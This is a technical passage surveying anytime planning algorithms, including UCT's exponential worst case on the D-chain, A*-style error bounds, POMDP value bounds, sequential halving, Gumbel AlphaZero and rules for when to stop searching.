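The D-chain, which Coquelin and Munos devised in 2007, is the standard example of a small problem on which UCT would take longer to converge than any computer could run. Other planners maintain a bound on the best achievable result while they search, so they can report at any moment how far their current plan could be from the best one.

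### The D-chain

In a simple example, a driver on a motorway with $D$ exits can end the trip at any exit or drive on. Leaving at exit $i$ gives a reward of $1 - i/D$, and driving past every exit gives 1. With 25 exits, the rewards for leaving are 0.96, 0.92, 0.88 and so on down to 0.

Coquelin and Munos studied this road with plain UCT and with a polynomial variant whose bonus is $N^{1/4}/\sqrt{n_a}$. That is the form of the corrected UCT bonus with its constant set to 1. Let $m_d$ be the number of simulations that have driven past the first $d$ exits, so that $m_0$ counts all simulations. Consider the moment just before a simulation reaches the end for the first time. Every simulation that drove past exit $d$ has left at a later one, so those simulations average at most $1 - (d+1)/D$, while exit $d$ pays $1 - d/D$. The planner drives past exit $d$ only if the bonus for driving on makes up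 this difference of at least $1/D$:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sqrt{m_{d-1}}}{m_d}} \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{\sqrt{m_{d-1}}}{m_{d-1}-m_d}} \;\ge\; \frac1D .$$

Dropping the second term and squaring twice gives

$$m_{d-1} \;\ge\; \left(\frac{m_d}{D^2}\right)^2 .$$

Suppose $D = 25$ and ten million simulations have passed some exit. Then at least $(10^7/625)^2$, or 256 million, must have reached it. At least 168 billion must have reached the exit before that, and about $7 \times 10^{16}$ the one before that. The squaring applies only when $m_d$ exceeds $D^4$, which is 390,625 here. Below that, Orseau and Munos use a weaker argument. The bonus for driving on must exceed the bonus for leaving, so fewer simulations have driven on than have left, and the counts at least double from each exit to the one before it. Combining the two parts, they prove that the planner needs at least $2^{2^k}$ simulations, with $k =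 \lfloor D - 2 - 4\log_2 D \rfloor$.

For 25 exits they state a minimum of $2^{1024}$ simulations, a number with 309 digits. Breadth-first search, which simply tries every path in a binary tree of that depth, takes about $2^{25}$ steps, or 34 million. The closed formula is too loose to give their figure, since it yields only $2^{16}$ at $D = 25$ and first reaches $2^{1024}$ at $D = 32$. But the figure itself is safe. Solving the first inequality exit by exit, with its second term kept, gives these minimum counts for $D = 25$:

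| Exits already passed | Simulations that must have got that far |
|---|---|
| 24 | 1 |
| 20 | 33 |
| 16 | 860 |
| 12 | about 51,000 |
| 8 | about 1 billion |
| 4 | about $10^{60}$ |
| 0 (all simulations) | more than $10^{800}$ |

Orseau and Munos extend the argument to AlphaZero's rule, assuming the network gives both actions equal weight, which makes $c$ half of $c_{\text{puct}}$. Plain UCT does worst because its logarithmic bonus grows most slowly.

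| Selection rule | Recursion | Least number of simulations | Their example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial UCT | $m_{d-1} \ge (m_d/D^2)^2$ | $2^{2^k}$, $k = \lfloor D-2-4\log_2 D\rfloor$ | $D=25$: $2^{1024}$ |
| AlphaZero | $m_{d-1} \ge (m_d/cD)^2$ | $2^{2^k}$, $k = \lfloor D-1-2\log_2 (cD)\rfloor$ | $D=20$, $c=2$: $2^{2048}$ |
| UCT | $m_{d-1} \ge e^{m_d/2D^2}$ | a tower of $\lfloor D-3\log_2 D-3\rfloor$ exponentials | $D=16$: $e^{e^{25}}$ |

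The last two examples also exceed what the closed formulas yield, and they too hold when one solves the full inequalities level by level.

The 2007 paper claimed even larger numbers, such as $10^{156837}$ simulations for the polynomial variant at $D = 20$, but its proof has an error. Each round of squaring also squares the divisor, so the exponent of $D$ should grow as $1 + 2 + 4 + \dots$, but Coquelin and Munos wrote $1 + 2 + 3 + \dots$. With the correct exponent, the divisor outgrows the numerator and the bound becomes trivial. Their UCT recursion had a similar gap. Starting from a count of 2, it gives $e^{2/2D^2}$, which is barely above 1, so the tower of exponentials never starts to grow. The 2024 paper repaired both proofs by using the doubling to reach a count from which the fast growth can start.

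This is consistent with the corrected convergence theorem, because the large constants it requires make the planner search almost evenly, which is a sensible way to search a D-chain. Coquelin and Munos proposed a similar remedy, multiplying the bonus by a factor that grows roughly as $(1+\sqrt2)^{D-d}$, where $D-d$ is the number of levels below the node. With high probability, the cumulative regret after $n$ simulations is then of order $(1+\sqrt2)^D\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors. However, the planner can no longer exploit an easy tree. Even if one branch contained only zeros and the other only ones, it would sample both almost equally for a time exponential in $D$.

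### Trees on which UCT does well, and traps in chess

The D-chain is a worst case, but a small change to the planner makes it easy. Each exit ends the simulation, so a planner that never repeats a completed path tries each of the 25 exits once and reaches the end on its 26th simulation. Orseau and Munos note this and restore the difficulty by assuming that the tree is infinite, which forces the planner to revisit the same nodes in search of something better. Random rewards would also restore it, since one visit would no longer be enough to determine an exit's average reward.

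Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, studied trees on which UCT succeeds. They planted a winning strategy for one player in a binary game tree. That player wins by choosing correctly at a few critical points, whatever else happens, but after a wrong choice at any of them the result is random. In their fitted formula, the time to settle the first critical choice grows as $2.37^{d/2}$, where $d$ is the depth of that choice. At depth 20 this factor is about 5,600, while the tree has about a million positions at that level.

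The growth with depth comes from the opponent, who keeps switching replies and so forces the search to solve about $2^{d/2}$ positions. A lone planner such as the driver can settle on one of several equally good roads and continue from there. Ramanujan and colleagues argue that for a lone planner, only the number of critical choices matters, not their depth. The D-chain is about as hard as a tree can be by this measure, because it has a critical choice at every level and the rewards make the wrong action look better at each one.

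Bad luck early in the search is expensive even on the friendlier trees, because UCT averages all its results. If a node has an average of $v$ after $n$ simulations, and every later simulation wins a full point, the average reaches a target $\tau$ only after another

$$n\,\frac{\tau - v}{1-\tau}$$

simulations. A node that averaged 0.2 over 1,000 simulations needs 1,667 straight wins to reach 0.7. In one group of test trees, where the winning player's strategy lay near the root and the opponent's lay deep, UCT took about 560 simulations when its first samples favoured the right move and 3,800 when they favoured the wrong one.

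Many chess positions expose this weakness. A trap is a position in which one plausible move gives the opponent a short forced win. In a soft trap, the opponent gains a large advantage instead. Suppose a bad move allows 29 harmless replies and one crushing one. Until the search concentrates on the crushing reply, that reply barely affects the average. Ramanujan and colleagues analysed 50 complete grandmaster games with two exhaustive searches, one looking two levels ahead and the other eight. In 52% of the games, the two searches disagreed strongly at least once about the value of the best move. In one of their examples, the black king is in check. The shallow search rates moving it to the corner as safe, but White can then trap a rook by advancing a pawn. The correct move is a pawn move that prevents this.

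In their matches, UCT without any chess knowledge scored between 74% and 96% against exhaustive search that examined a similar number of positions. But when both used the evaluator from GNU Chess, UCT needed 50,000 simulations to play about as well as an exhaustive search two levels deep. They conclude that UCT struggles at chess mainly because of the shape of the game tree, and less because it lacks a good evaluator. AlphaZero later played very strong chess with tree search, but it relied on its trained network.

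### Sparse sampling

Sparse sampling, introduced by Kearns, Mansour and Ng, avoids the D-chain's problem by sampling every action equally, whatever earlier samples returned. The planner samples each of the $k$ actions $C$ times from the present state and does the same at every state it reaches, down to a depth of $H$. It then works back up the tree, averaging over the samples and taking the best action at each node. This takes about $(kC)^H$ simulator calls. The value of $C$ needed for a given accuracy depends on the horizon, the range of rewards and the number of actions, but not on the number of states, because an average of $C$ random draws is about equally accurate whether the simulator draws from a hundred possible states or from $10^{39}$.

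On the 25-exit road, where nothing is random, one sample per action is enough, and sparse sampling again takes about $2^{25}$ calls. So it has a finite worst case that anyone can compute in advance, which UCT lacks. But the number of calls grows exponentially with search depth. A network defender with 145 actions and ten samples per action would need 2.1 million simulator steps to look two moves ahead, or 35 minutes at 1,000 steps a second. Looking three moves ahead would take 35 days, and the theorem requires many more than ten samples. Sparse sampling is also a contract algorithm, since $C$ and $H$ must be fixed before it starts.

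The compute needed by newer versions of sparse sampling still grows exponentially with the horizon. *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (Massas and Indelman, 2026) compares its planner with a robust version that guards against errors in the model. Its compute is also independent of the number of states, but at a horizon of 11 the robust version was too slow to include in the tests, even on a 16 × 16 grid.

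### Plans that come with an error bound

UCT's average for an action may be above or below the true value, and UCT does not compute which. A planner can compute how large its remaining error could be if it can compare its current plan with a bound that even the best plan cannot beat. The path-finding algorithm A* has such a bound. For each junction $n$ it computes $f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$, where $g(n)$ is the time taken to reach the junction and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the remaining time that must never be too high. One such estimate is the time needed to cover the straight-line distance to the station at the top speed limit.

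Plain A* explores junctions in order of $f$ and returns nothing until it has found the optimal route. Weighted A* multiplies $h$ by a weight $w$ above 1, which favours junctions close to the goal and finds a decent route sooner. Anytime weighted A*, which Hansen and Zhou developed, doesn't stop there. It continues to explore, discards any junction whose unweighted $f$ is no better than the best route so far, and tracks the lowest $f$ among the junctions still open, meaning those it has reached but not yet explored. No undiscovered route can be shorter than that, so

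$$\frac{\text{cost of best plan so far}}{\text{cost of optimal plan}} \;\le\; \frac{\text{cost of best plan so far}}{\text{lowest } f \text{ still open}} .$$

In a small example with $w = 2$, a driver can reach junction A in 10 minutes from the start, B in 14 and C in 6. The estimated remaining times to the station are 14, 8 and 18 minutes, so $f$ is 24, 22 and 24. The weighted scores are 38, 30 and 42, so the planner explores B first. B is 16 minutes from the station, which gives a route of 30 minutes. A leads to junction E in 6 minutes, and E is 12 minutes from the station. C leads to junction F in 12 minutes, and F is 11 minutes from the station. The estimate of the remaining time is 9 minutes at both E and F.

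| Junction explored | Best route so far (minutes) | Lowest $f$ still open | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | none | 22 | |
| B | 30 | 24 | 1.25 |
| A | 30 | 24 | 1.25 |
| E | 28 | 24 | 1.17 |
| C | 28 | 27 | 1.04 |
| F | 28 | none | 1 |

After exploring B, the planner can guarantee that its route is at most 25% longer than the shortest one. It finds the shortest route when it explores E, but must explore two more junctions to prove that no shorter route exists.

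Hansen and Zhou saw the same lag between finding the optimal plan and proving it optimal when they ran the algorithm on eight benchmark planning problems with $w = 2$. On six of them, it found the optimal plan in less than 15% of the search, and on one of those six in 0.2%. On the other two, it took 69% and 99%. When they aligned protein sequences, the algorithm found the best alignment after a tenth of the running time and spent the rest proving it was optimal. A user who waits for the ratio to reach 1 therefore often keeps waiting long after the answer has stopped improving. Even with the proof included, the anytime version finished sooner than plain A* on six of the eight planning problems, because good early plans let it discard more junctions.

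ARA* (Anytime Repairing A*), by Likhachev, Gordon and Thrun, uses its current weight as the guarantee, because a route that weighted A* finds with weight $w$ costs at most $w$ times the optimum. It starts with a high weight and lowers it a little after each route, reusing the earlier search. If it lowers the weight in steps of 0.2 in the example above, it finds the 30-minute route at 2.0, with a guarantee of 2. At 1.8 and 1.6 the weighted scores of A and C are still above 30, so ARA* explores nothing new, and the guarantee for the same route falls to 1.6. At 1.4 the score of A drops to 29.6, and ARA* explores A and E and finds the 28-minute route. At 1.2 it explores C, and at 1.0 it explores F and proves its route optimal.

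Hansen and Zhou prove that the ratio based on open junctions is always tighter than the weight, and it also falls when the weight stays fixed. In the example, the ratio is 1.25 for the first route, while the weight guarantees only 2. Unlike anytime weighted A*, ARA* puts a junction on a waiting list until the next drop in weight if it finds a better path to that junction after exploring it. This saves work when many routes are nearly equal, as in its inventors' robot navigation problems. On the Eight Puzzle with a starting weight of 3, ARA* explored about 4.5 times as many positions as anytime weighted A*, because the postponed improvements hid better solutions.

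### Motion planners that converge without a bound

A robot arm moves through a continuous space, so a planner cannot try every position. RRT* samples random positions, joins them into a tree of collision-free movements, and reconnects the tree whenever a new sample offers a shorter path. It is asymptotically optimal, which Salzman and Halperin (2014) define in *Asymptotically-Optimal Motion Planning using Lower Bounds on Cost* to mean that the cost of its path converges to the optimal cost if it runs for long enough. Hou, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) object in *Posterior Sampling for Anytime Motion Planning on Graphs with Expensive-to-Evaluate Edges* that this does not answer a user's two main questions, which are how far from optimal the path will be for a given budget and how much a larger budget would help. They add that RRT* has no guaranteed rate of convergence and is often slow in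 practice.

A planner can always compare its path with the straight line to the goal, but more search never improves that bound when an obstacle blocks the line. Salzman and Halperin compute better bounds by finding the shortest path through the sampled positions while ignoring obstacles. This takes little compute and never overestimates the shortest collision-free path through those positions. Using the bounds to guide the search produced shorter paths two to three times faster in some simulated scenarios. However, the bounds apply only to the positions sampled so far. They don't limit the distance to the true optimum, because a denser sample might reveal a narrow gap with a much shorter path through it.

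Hou and colleagues fix the set of positions and movements in advance and assume a probability that each movement is blocked. Their planner repeatedly draws a possible world from these probabilities and tests the shortest path in it. Its expected regret, summed over $T$ steps, grows only about as fast as $\sqrt T$, so the average excess length shrinks as $T$ grows. This bound applies to the average over many worlds and does not measure the gap in any one of them.

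Convergence can also be weaker than it sounds. Hauser and Zhou (2015), in *Asymptotically Optimal Planning by Feasible Kinodynamic Planning in State-Cost Space*, give the example of a planner that has failed to find a path after $t$ seconds with probability $1/t$. It fails one time in ten after 10 seconds and one time in a thousand after 1,000, so success becomes certain in the limit. The expected running time is the integral of the failure probability, which is 1 for the first second and $1/t$ after that:

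$$\mathbb E[\text{time}] = 1 + \int_1^\infty \frac{dt}{t} = \infty .$$

If the probability that a run is still unfinished after t seconds is 1/t, for t of at least 1, the expected finishing time is infinite, because each tenfold increase in time adds another 2.3 seconds to the expectation. This is easy to miss in tests, since half of all runs finish within 2 seconds and a user who gives up after 1,000 seconds waits about 8 seconds on average. If the probability instead halved every second, the expected time would be 1.4 seconds.

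UCT has the same problem in the earlier example of the two roads. With $c = 0.5$, UCT converges, but the expected delay before it tries the better road again is infinite, because the chance of waiting at least $n$ simulations falls more slowly than $1/n$. With $c = \sqrt2$, the expected delay is finite.

Hauser and Zhou also describe a way to guarantee that a path is near-optimal. It requires a planner that can decide with certainty whether any path exists below a given cost. After finding a path, the planner searches for another that is cheaper by at least $\varepsilon$. If it reports that none exists, the current path is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Planners that rely on random sampling cannot establish this, because they may keep searching when no cheaper path exists. Hauser and Zhou's own method therefore searches for ever cheaper paths without a final proof. When it uses one particular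 planner as its subroutine, its expected time to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum is at most of order $\varepsilon^{-2}\ln\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, a bound that roughly quadruples when $\varepsilon$ is halved.

### Bounds for planners that cannot see the state

Methods for POMDPs often yield a statistical lower bound on the value of their policy but no upper bound on the best achievable value, as *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (2025) points out. Two established solvers, HSVI and SARSOP, compute both. For the upper bound, they start from an easier problem in which the agent learns the true state one step late, and whose value can't be lower than the original's. But these solvers must compute a full belief at every node, which limits them to fairly small state spaces.

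Barenboim and Indelman (2023), in *Online POMDP Planning with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees*, attach bounds to planners that sample, such as POMCP. Their method adds up the exact probabilities of the futures in the search tree, then gets one bound by assuming the best possible reward for the remaining probability and the other by assuming the worst. Suppose every trip takes between 20 and 60 minutes. Simulated trips over the ring road cover 90% of the probability and average 30 minutes, so the true average lies between 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 minutes and 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 60 = 33 minutes. Simulated trips over the bridge cover 80% and average 40 minutes, which puts the true average between 36 and 44. The ranges don't overlap, so the planner can permanently discard the bridge.

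In the simplest version, where each node has a full belief and the planner samples only observations, the bound for a fixed policy $\pi$ is

$$\left|V^\pi - \bar V^\pi\right| \;\le\; R_{\max} \sum_{k=1}^{T} (1 - p_k).$$

Here $V^\pi$ is the policy's true value, $\bar V^\pi$ is the part of it that comes from futures in the tree, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward or penalty in one step, $T$ is the number of steps ahead, and $p_k$ is the probability that the first $k$ steps stay inside the tree. If 5% of the remaining probability leaves the tree at each of ten steps and $R_{\max}$ is 1, $\bar V^\pi$ differs from $V^\pi$ by at most 2.4. To bound the best policy's value as well, the planner takes the highest upper bound among the actions at each node and passes it up the tree.

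These bounds always hold, however the planner chose its samples, whereas Kong and Indelman's bound holds only with a certain probability. POMCP never rules out an action, so it keeps trying bad ones indefinitely. A planner with deterministic bounds can stop once one action's lower bound exceeds every other action's upper bound. Barenboim and Indelman also prove that a search guided by the bounds reaches the optimal value in a finite number of iterations. One of their three modified planners explores exactly as POMCP does and uses the bounds only to choose the final action, and they report that even this improved its results.

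*Open-loop POMDP Simplification and Safe Skipping of Replanning with Formal Performance Guarantees* (2026) bounds the value of each action by solving two easier problems. For a driver in a city, the upper bound is how well they could do if they saw the whole city, and the lower bound is how well they could do if they had to fix the route in advance and ignore the radio. If the ranges for different actions overlap, the planner replaces parts of the easier problems with the original one, which tightens the bounds step by step until they meet the true value.

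Massas and Indelman extend deterministic bounds to MDPs with uncertain transition probabilities. Their planner looks for the action with the best result under the worst model in a given set. In one run on a frozen lake with holes, it soon eliminated the moves up and down, which led towards holes, then used its remaining simulations on left and right until it had proved that left was best. Decisions took 5 to 6 milliseconds whether the lake had a hundred squares or a million, because the computation involves only the states in the search tree. Another robust planner, which uses the whole state space, went from 2 milliseconds to 11.6 seconds as the lake grew.

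To compute these guarantees, the planner must know the exact probability of each transition and, in a POMDP, of each observation and starting state, whereas POMCP needs only random samples from a simulator. The guarantees are also informative only if the search tree covers much of the probability. If each step has 1,000 equally likely outcomes, each plan has a billion possible futures after three steps. A million simulations then cover at most 0.1% of them, and the range for each action's value is almost as wide as it was before the search.

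## Allocating a budget within a decision and deciding when to stop

UCT's selection rule comes from a method that keeps cumulative regret low, but a planner that acts only after simulating needs low simple regret. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) illustrates the difference with two kinds of product test. A doctor testing treatments on severely ill patients wants as few of them as possible to get the worse treatment, so cumulative regret is the right measure. A cosmetics firm tests its creams before selling any, so only the simple regret of its final choice matters, as it does for a planner.

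### Low cumulative regret and poor final choices

Bubeck and colleagues proved that the two aims conflict. Suppose a rule keeps its expected cumulative regret below a constant times some function $\varepsilon(n)$ on every bandit problem with payoffs of 0 or 1. Then for any set of at least three such slot machines, all with different success rates below 1, there is an order of the machines and a constant $D$ for which

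$$\mathbb E[\text{simple regret}] \;\ge\; \frac{\Delta}{2}\,e^{-D\,\varepsilon(n)},$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best machine and the next best. The bandit rule behind UCT has $\varepsilon(n) = \ln n$, so its simple regret can fall no faster than a power of $n$. The plainest alternative is to try all $K$ machines equally often and take the one with the highest average. Its expected simple regret is at most

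$$\sum_i \Delta_i\, e^{-\Delta_i^2 \lfloor n/K \rfloor},$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the gap between machine $i$ and the best. Doubling the budget squares each exponential factor here, whereas doubling it divides a bound of the form $n^{-2}$ by only four.

The conflict arises because a rule with low cumulative regret can neglect the best action after an unlucky start. In the earlier example of two roads, the ring road always scores 0.5 and the bridge scores 1 on 60% of trips. The bridge has a 0.4% chance of failing on its first six trips. If it does, UCT with $c = 0.5$ doesn't try it again within the first 1,000 simulations and picks the ring road. Equal sampling tries each road 500 times and picks the wrong one about three times in a million.

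With many actions and a modest budget, the UCT-style rule does better than equal sampling. In the earlier case of 500 simulations spread evenly over 145 actions, most simulations go to actions that a few tries would have ruled out. Bubeck and colleagues simulated problems with 20 actions, 10,000 runs each, and found that the UCT-style rule had lower simple regret at moderate budgets. Equal sampling had lower simple regret at large budgets, but by then the regret of both is often too small to measure. A planner with a few seconds may therefore never reach the limit the theorem describes.

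### Splitting each simulation between two jobs

A planner shouldn't sample all actions equally throughout a tree, because the estimate for an action depends on what the planner does afterwards. For example, if a route planner simulates random turns after a bridge, crossing the bridge looks worse than it is. *Simple Regret Optimization in Online Planning for Markov Decision Processes* (Feldman and Domshlak, 2012) points out that at every node below the root, the search must both find the best action and estimate that action's value for the node above. UCT uses each simulation for both purposes.

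Their planner, BRUE, separates them. Each simulation has a switching depth, which cycles through all the depths of the tree from one simulation to the next. The planner picks random actions down to that depth and the actions with the best estimates so far below it. It then updates only the estimate of the last random action. If the driver looks four junctions ahead and the switch comes after the third, the planner makes three random turns, takes the fourth turn with the best estimate, and uses the result to update only the third turn's estimate. It doesn't update the first two because the result was affected by the random turns that followed them.

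After $n$ simulations, BRUE's simple regret is at most $H c\,e^{-c'n}$, where $H$ is the horizon and $c$ and $c'$ depend on the problem. Earlier planners for general MDPs guaranteed only that simple regret falls as a power of $n$. But BRUE's bound can take many simulations to become useful. For a problem with two steps, two actions at each step, outcome probabilities of at least one half and a gap of 0.1 between the actions at the last step, the published formulas give $c \approx 2 \times 10^{10}$ and $c' \approx 9 \times 10^{-7}$. The bound is then no better than the trivial bound until about 26 million simulations, after which it falls tenfold with every further 2.5 million. The number of simulations needed to beat the trivial bound grows roughly as a constant to the power $H^2$, which is still far smaller than UCT's worst case on the D-chain.

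In practice BRUE needed far fewer simulations than that. Feldman and Domshlak tested it from 1,000 random starting states on a sailing problem, in which a boat crosses a grid under shifting wind. UCT hardly improved with time even on a 5 × 5 grid. A variant of UCT that picks a random action at the root half the time did much better on small grids, and BRUE beat both except at short deadlines. A version of BRUE that averages only the most recent 90% of results, discarding some of the early poor play, did better still. Feldman and Domshlak suggest that BRUE may be weaker at short deadlines because it divides its effort equally among all depths. Concentrating near the root may work better when time is short.

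### Sequential halving

A compromise between equal sampling and UCT is to sample the remaining actions equally while repeatedly dropping those with the lowest averages. *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Audibert, Bubeck and Munos) proposed dropping one action at a time. *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013) introduced sequential halving, which drops half of them at a time. For $K$ actions, it divides the budget equally among $\lceil \log_2 K \rceil$ phases, divides each phase's share equally among the remaining actions, and discards the half with the lower averages at the end of each phase. With 8 actions and 240 simulations, there are three phases of 80 simulations.

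| Phase | Actions left | Simulations for each | Total so far for each survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 2 | 40 | 70 |

With 240 simulations and eight actions, equal sampling gives each action 30. Sequential halving splits the same budget evenly over three phases and drops the lower-scoring half of the actions after each, so the last two actions get 70 simulations each. The first phase is a weak test because each action gets only ten simulations, but the best action is eliminated there only if at least four of its seven rivals outscore it.

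The effect is larger with more actions. Suppose a planner has 14,500 simulations for the 145 actions in CAGE-2. Equal sampling gives each action 100. Halving starts with 12 each, and its two finalists end with more than 2,200 each. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the standard error of the difference between two averages is then at most about 0.015, compared with at most about 0.07 under equal sampling. An action whose true average payoff is 0.1 below the best would look better than the best action fairly often under equal sampling, but almost never in the final phase of halving.

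Zhao, Stephens and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Simple Regret*, explain what sets the budget that halving needs. Apart from logarithmic factors, the chance of missing the best action after $T$ simulations is at most

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{T}{H_2}\right), \qquad H_2 = \max_{i \ge 2} \frac{i}{\Delta_i^2},$$

where $\Delta_i$ is now the gap of the $i$-th best action. A close rival raises $H_2$, and so does a long list of mediocre ones. Zhao and colleagues proved a sharper result for a planner that would accept any action within $\epsilon$ of the best. If many actions are that good, the required budget shrinks, because the method has to keep only one of them. In one family of problems it is of order $1/\epsilon^2$ regardless of the number of actions. That suits a network defender, who may have several nearly equivalent responses to an alarm and loses little by picking any of them.

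### What Gumbel AlphaZero gained

Halving cannot complete even its first phase when there are fewer simulations than actions. Zhao and colleagues instead run halving on progressively larger random subsets of the actions. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) uses a trained network to choose the subset. Its planners, Gumbel AlphaZero and Gumbel MuZero, modify AlphaZero and the related MuZero, which learns its own model of the game.

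Searching only the actions that the network rates most probable can make play worse than sampling an action from the network. In an example from Danihelka and colleagues, three actions have true values of 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sampling from the network earns 0.2 on average, while searching the two most probable actions earns 0 because it leaves out the good one. The planner can instead sample the subset by adding a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each action's probability and keeping the $m$ actions with the highest sums. This draws $m$ different actions according to the network's probabilities. In the example, a draw of two includes the good action 49% of the time. Sequential halving then picks one action from the subset by comparing sums of the same random number, the log-probability and the scaled search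 result. Danihelka and colleagues proved that if the search evaluates actions correctly, the chosen action is on average at least as good as one drawn from the network.

On 9 × 9 Go, MuZero failed to learn when trained with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with 2. Every program used 800 simulations per move at evaluation, so the result shows that Gumbel MuZero can train with few simulations but doesn't measure how well it plays with only 2. On full-size Go with 400 simulations per move, Gumbel MuZero matched or exceeded MuZero, so its changes to the algorithm did not hurt performance at this larger budget.

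Halving explains little of the gain at the smallest budgets. When there are no more simulations than sampled actions, each action gets a single simulation and none remain for later phases. For this reason, Danihelka and colleagues credit the sampling for Gumbel MuZero's ability to learn Atari video games, too, with 2 simulations. Their Go programs sampled at most 16 actions and never more than the number of simulations, so halving played no part in any Go result at 16 simulations or fewer. The planner uses halving at larger budgets such as 200 simulations, which it spreads over 16 actions in four phases.

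### When the budget is unknown

Sequential halving is a contract algorithm because its phase lengths depend on the total budget. If a planner choosing among eight actions expects 240 simulations but has to stop after 80, it has tried each action ten times, which is the same as equal sampling. If it turns out to have 480, it has already discarded seven actions by the halfway point. Sagers, Winands and Soemers (2024), in *Anytime Sequential Halving in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, describe a simple fix for a known deadline: dividing the time, rather than the simulations, among the phases. A 15-second search over eight actions then has three 5-second phases, and the planner needs to know the deadline but not how fast its simulator runs.

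Their anytime version makes many small passes instead. With eight actions, each pass gives every action one simulation, then gives the best four two more each, then gives the best two four more each, for a total of 24. The next pass starts again with all eight actions and keeps their averages. After 240 simulations, the planner has made ten passes. If the ranking never changed, the top two actions have 70 simulations each, the next two have 30 each and the other four have 10 each, as in the table above. If an action's average recovers after unlucky early simulations, a later pass can promote it, which ordinary halving cannot do.

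Sagers and colleagues compared three planners on ten board games: UCT, ordinary halving at the root with UCT below it, and the anytime version of halving at the root. Each pair played 150 games per board game at each of seven budgets from 1,000 to 50,000 simulations per move. Ordinary halving did best overall, mainly at small budgets. In Hex, it won 79% of its games against UCT at 1,000 simulations and 55% at 50,000. The anytime version was perhaps slightly weaker than UCT at small budgets and level or slightly stronger at larger ones. Results varied by game. Ordinary halving won about three-quarters of its Gomoku games against UCT at every budget, but UCT won 63% of their Yavalath games at 10,000 simulations. Many of the other differences could be chance, since the margins of error were about eight percentage points.

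The doubling schedule described earlier also makes halving interruptible, but it can use up to four times the compute that the answer needed. Zhao and colleagues give this version the same guarantees as halving with a known budget. Salzman and Halperin quote a factor of only two for their motion planner, because they compare the total time with the longest run when that run finishes. They also reuse samples from earlier runs, which avoids some of the repeated work. A tree planner can also avoid some of it by keeping its tree between runs.

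### Choosing the action at the end

After the last simulation, the planner must use its counts and averages to choose one action. Feldman and Domshlak remark that nobody properly specified this step for UCT, and that different programs choose the action with the highest average, the one with the highest average plus bonus, the most visited one, or one drawn at random.

Suppose the ring road has averaged 0.70 over 400 simulations and the bridge 0.80 over 12. The bridge has the higher average, but the standard error of that average could be as large as 0.12, so its lead may be luck. Taking the most visited action avoids the trap. The theory favours it too. Bubeck and colleagues studied a version of the UCT-style rule with an exploration factor $\alpha > 1$. If it ends by taking the most played of $K$ actions, its expected simple regret is at most

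$$\frac{K}{\alpha-1}\left(\frac nK - 1\right)^{2(1-\alpha)}$$

once $n$ is large enough, a rate that doesn't depend on the gaps. Their bound for the highest average falls as $n^{-\rho\Delta^2/2}$, where $\rho$ depends only on $\alpha$. At a gap of 0.1, the exponent is $0.005\rho$, so the bound barely moves. Yet in their simulations the highest average did better, and they suspect that its bound is too loose.

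The choice between the two rules matters less for UCT than the example suggests. An action with a higher average and fewer visits than the most visited one also has a larger bonus, so UCT will not simulate the most visited action again while this holds. When the rules disagree, the search is shifting from one action to another, and a planner with time to spare should probably keep searching. AlphaZero's bonus also depends on the weight its network gives each action, so the rules can disagree for longer. After sequential halving, the two finalists have equal visit counts, so only their averages can separate them.

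### The value of one more second

When delay causes a loss, a planner should sometimes stop before using its whole budget. The value of computation is the expected improvement in the decision from further search, minus the loss from the delay. The planner should keep searching while this value is positive.

Suppose a planner's performance profile is $1 - e^{-t/5}$, where $t$ is in seconds and 1 is a perfect decision, and each second of delay costs 0.02. The net value is

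$$V(t) = 1 - e^{-t/5} - 0.02\,t .$$

Quality rises at a rate of $\tfrac15 e^{-t/5}$ per second. The best time to stop is when this rate falls to 0.02, so $e^{-t/5} = 0.1$ and $t = 5 \ln 10 \approx 11.5$ seconds.

| Stopping time (seconds) | Quality | Cost of delay | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| 11.5 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
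| 30 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The curve is flat near its peak, so stopping three seconds early or late loses only about 0.02. If the penalty for delay is 0.04 per second, the best stopping time falls to 8 seconds, and above 0.2 per second the planner shouldn't search at all.

An average profile doesn't reflect how well the current search is going. If the planner can observe its own quality, it can use that instead of elapsed time to decide when to stop. On this profile, each second removes about 18% of the remaining shortfall, so another second is worthwhile only while the shortfall exceeds 0.11. A search that reaches a quality of 0.9 after 6 seconds should stop, and one that has reached only 0.7 after 12 seconds should continue. This rule requires the planner to measure its shortfall. The planners with error bounds described earlier can at least compute an upper limit on it, while UCT has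 to rely on indirect signs, such as how long its top-ranked action has stayed the same.

A planner that looks only one simulation ahead can stop too early. Suppose the ring road has averaged 0.60 over 100 simulations and the bridge 0.55 over 100, with payoffs between 0 and 1. No outcome of the next nine simulations can reverse the order, so the value of one more is zero and the planner would stop. Yet a thousand more might well show that the bridge is better. The planner therefore has to estimate the value of a whole block of simulations, which is harder. On a problem like the D-chain, the averages give no sign that a better action has yet to be found.

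A learned stopping rule uses data instead of such estimates. Its designers run the planner on many practice problems for much longer than it will have in use. At regular intervals they record signs of progress, such as the elapsed time, the gap between the two best averages and the number of times the leading option has changed, along with how much the choice improved afterwards. A model trained on these records predicts the gain from continuing, and the planner stops when that gain is not worth the extra computing time. The rule may stop too early or too late on problems unlike the practice ones, and an unfamiliar attack on a network is likely to be such a problem.

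### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

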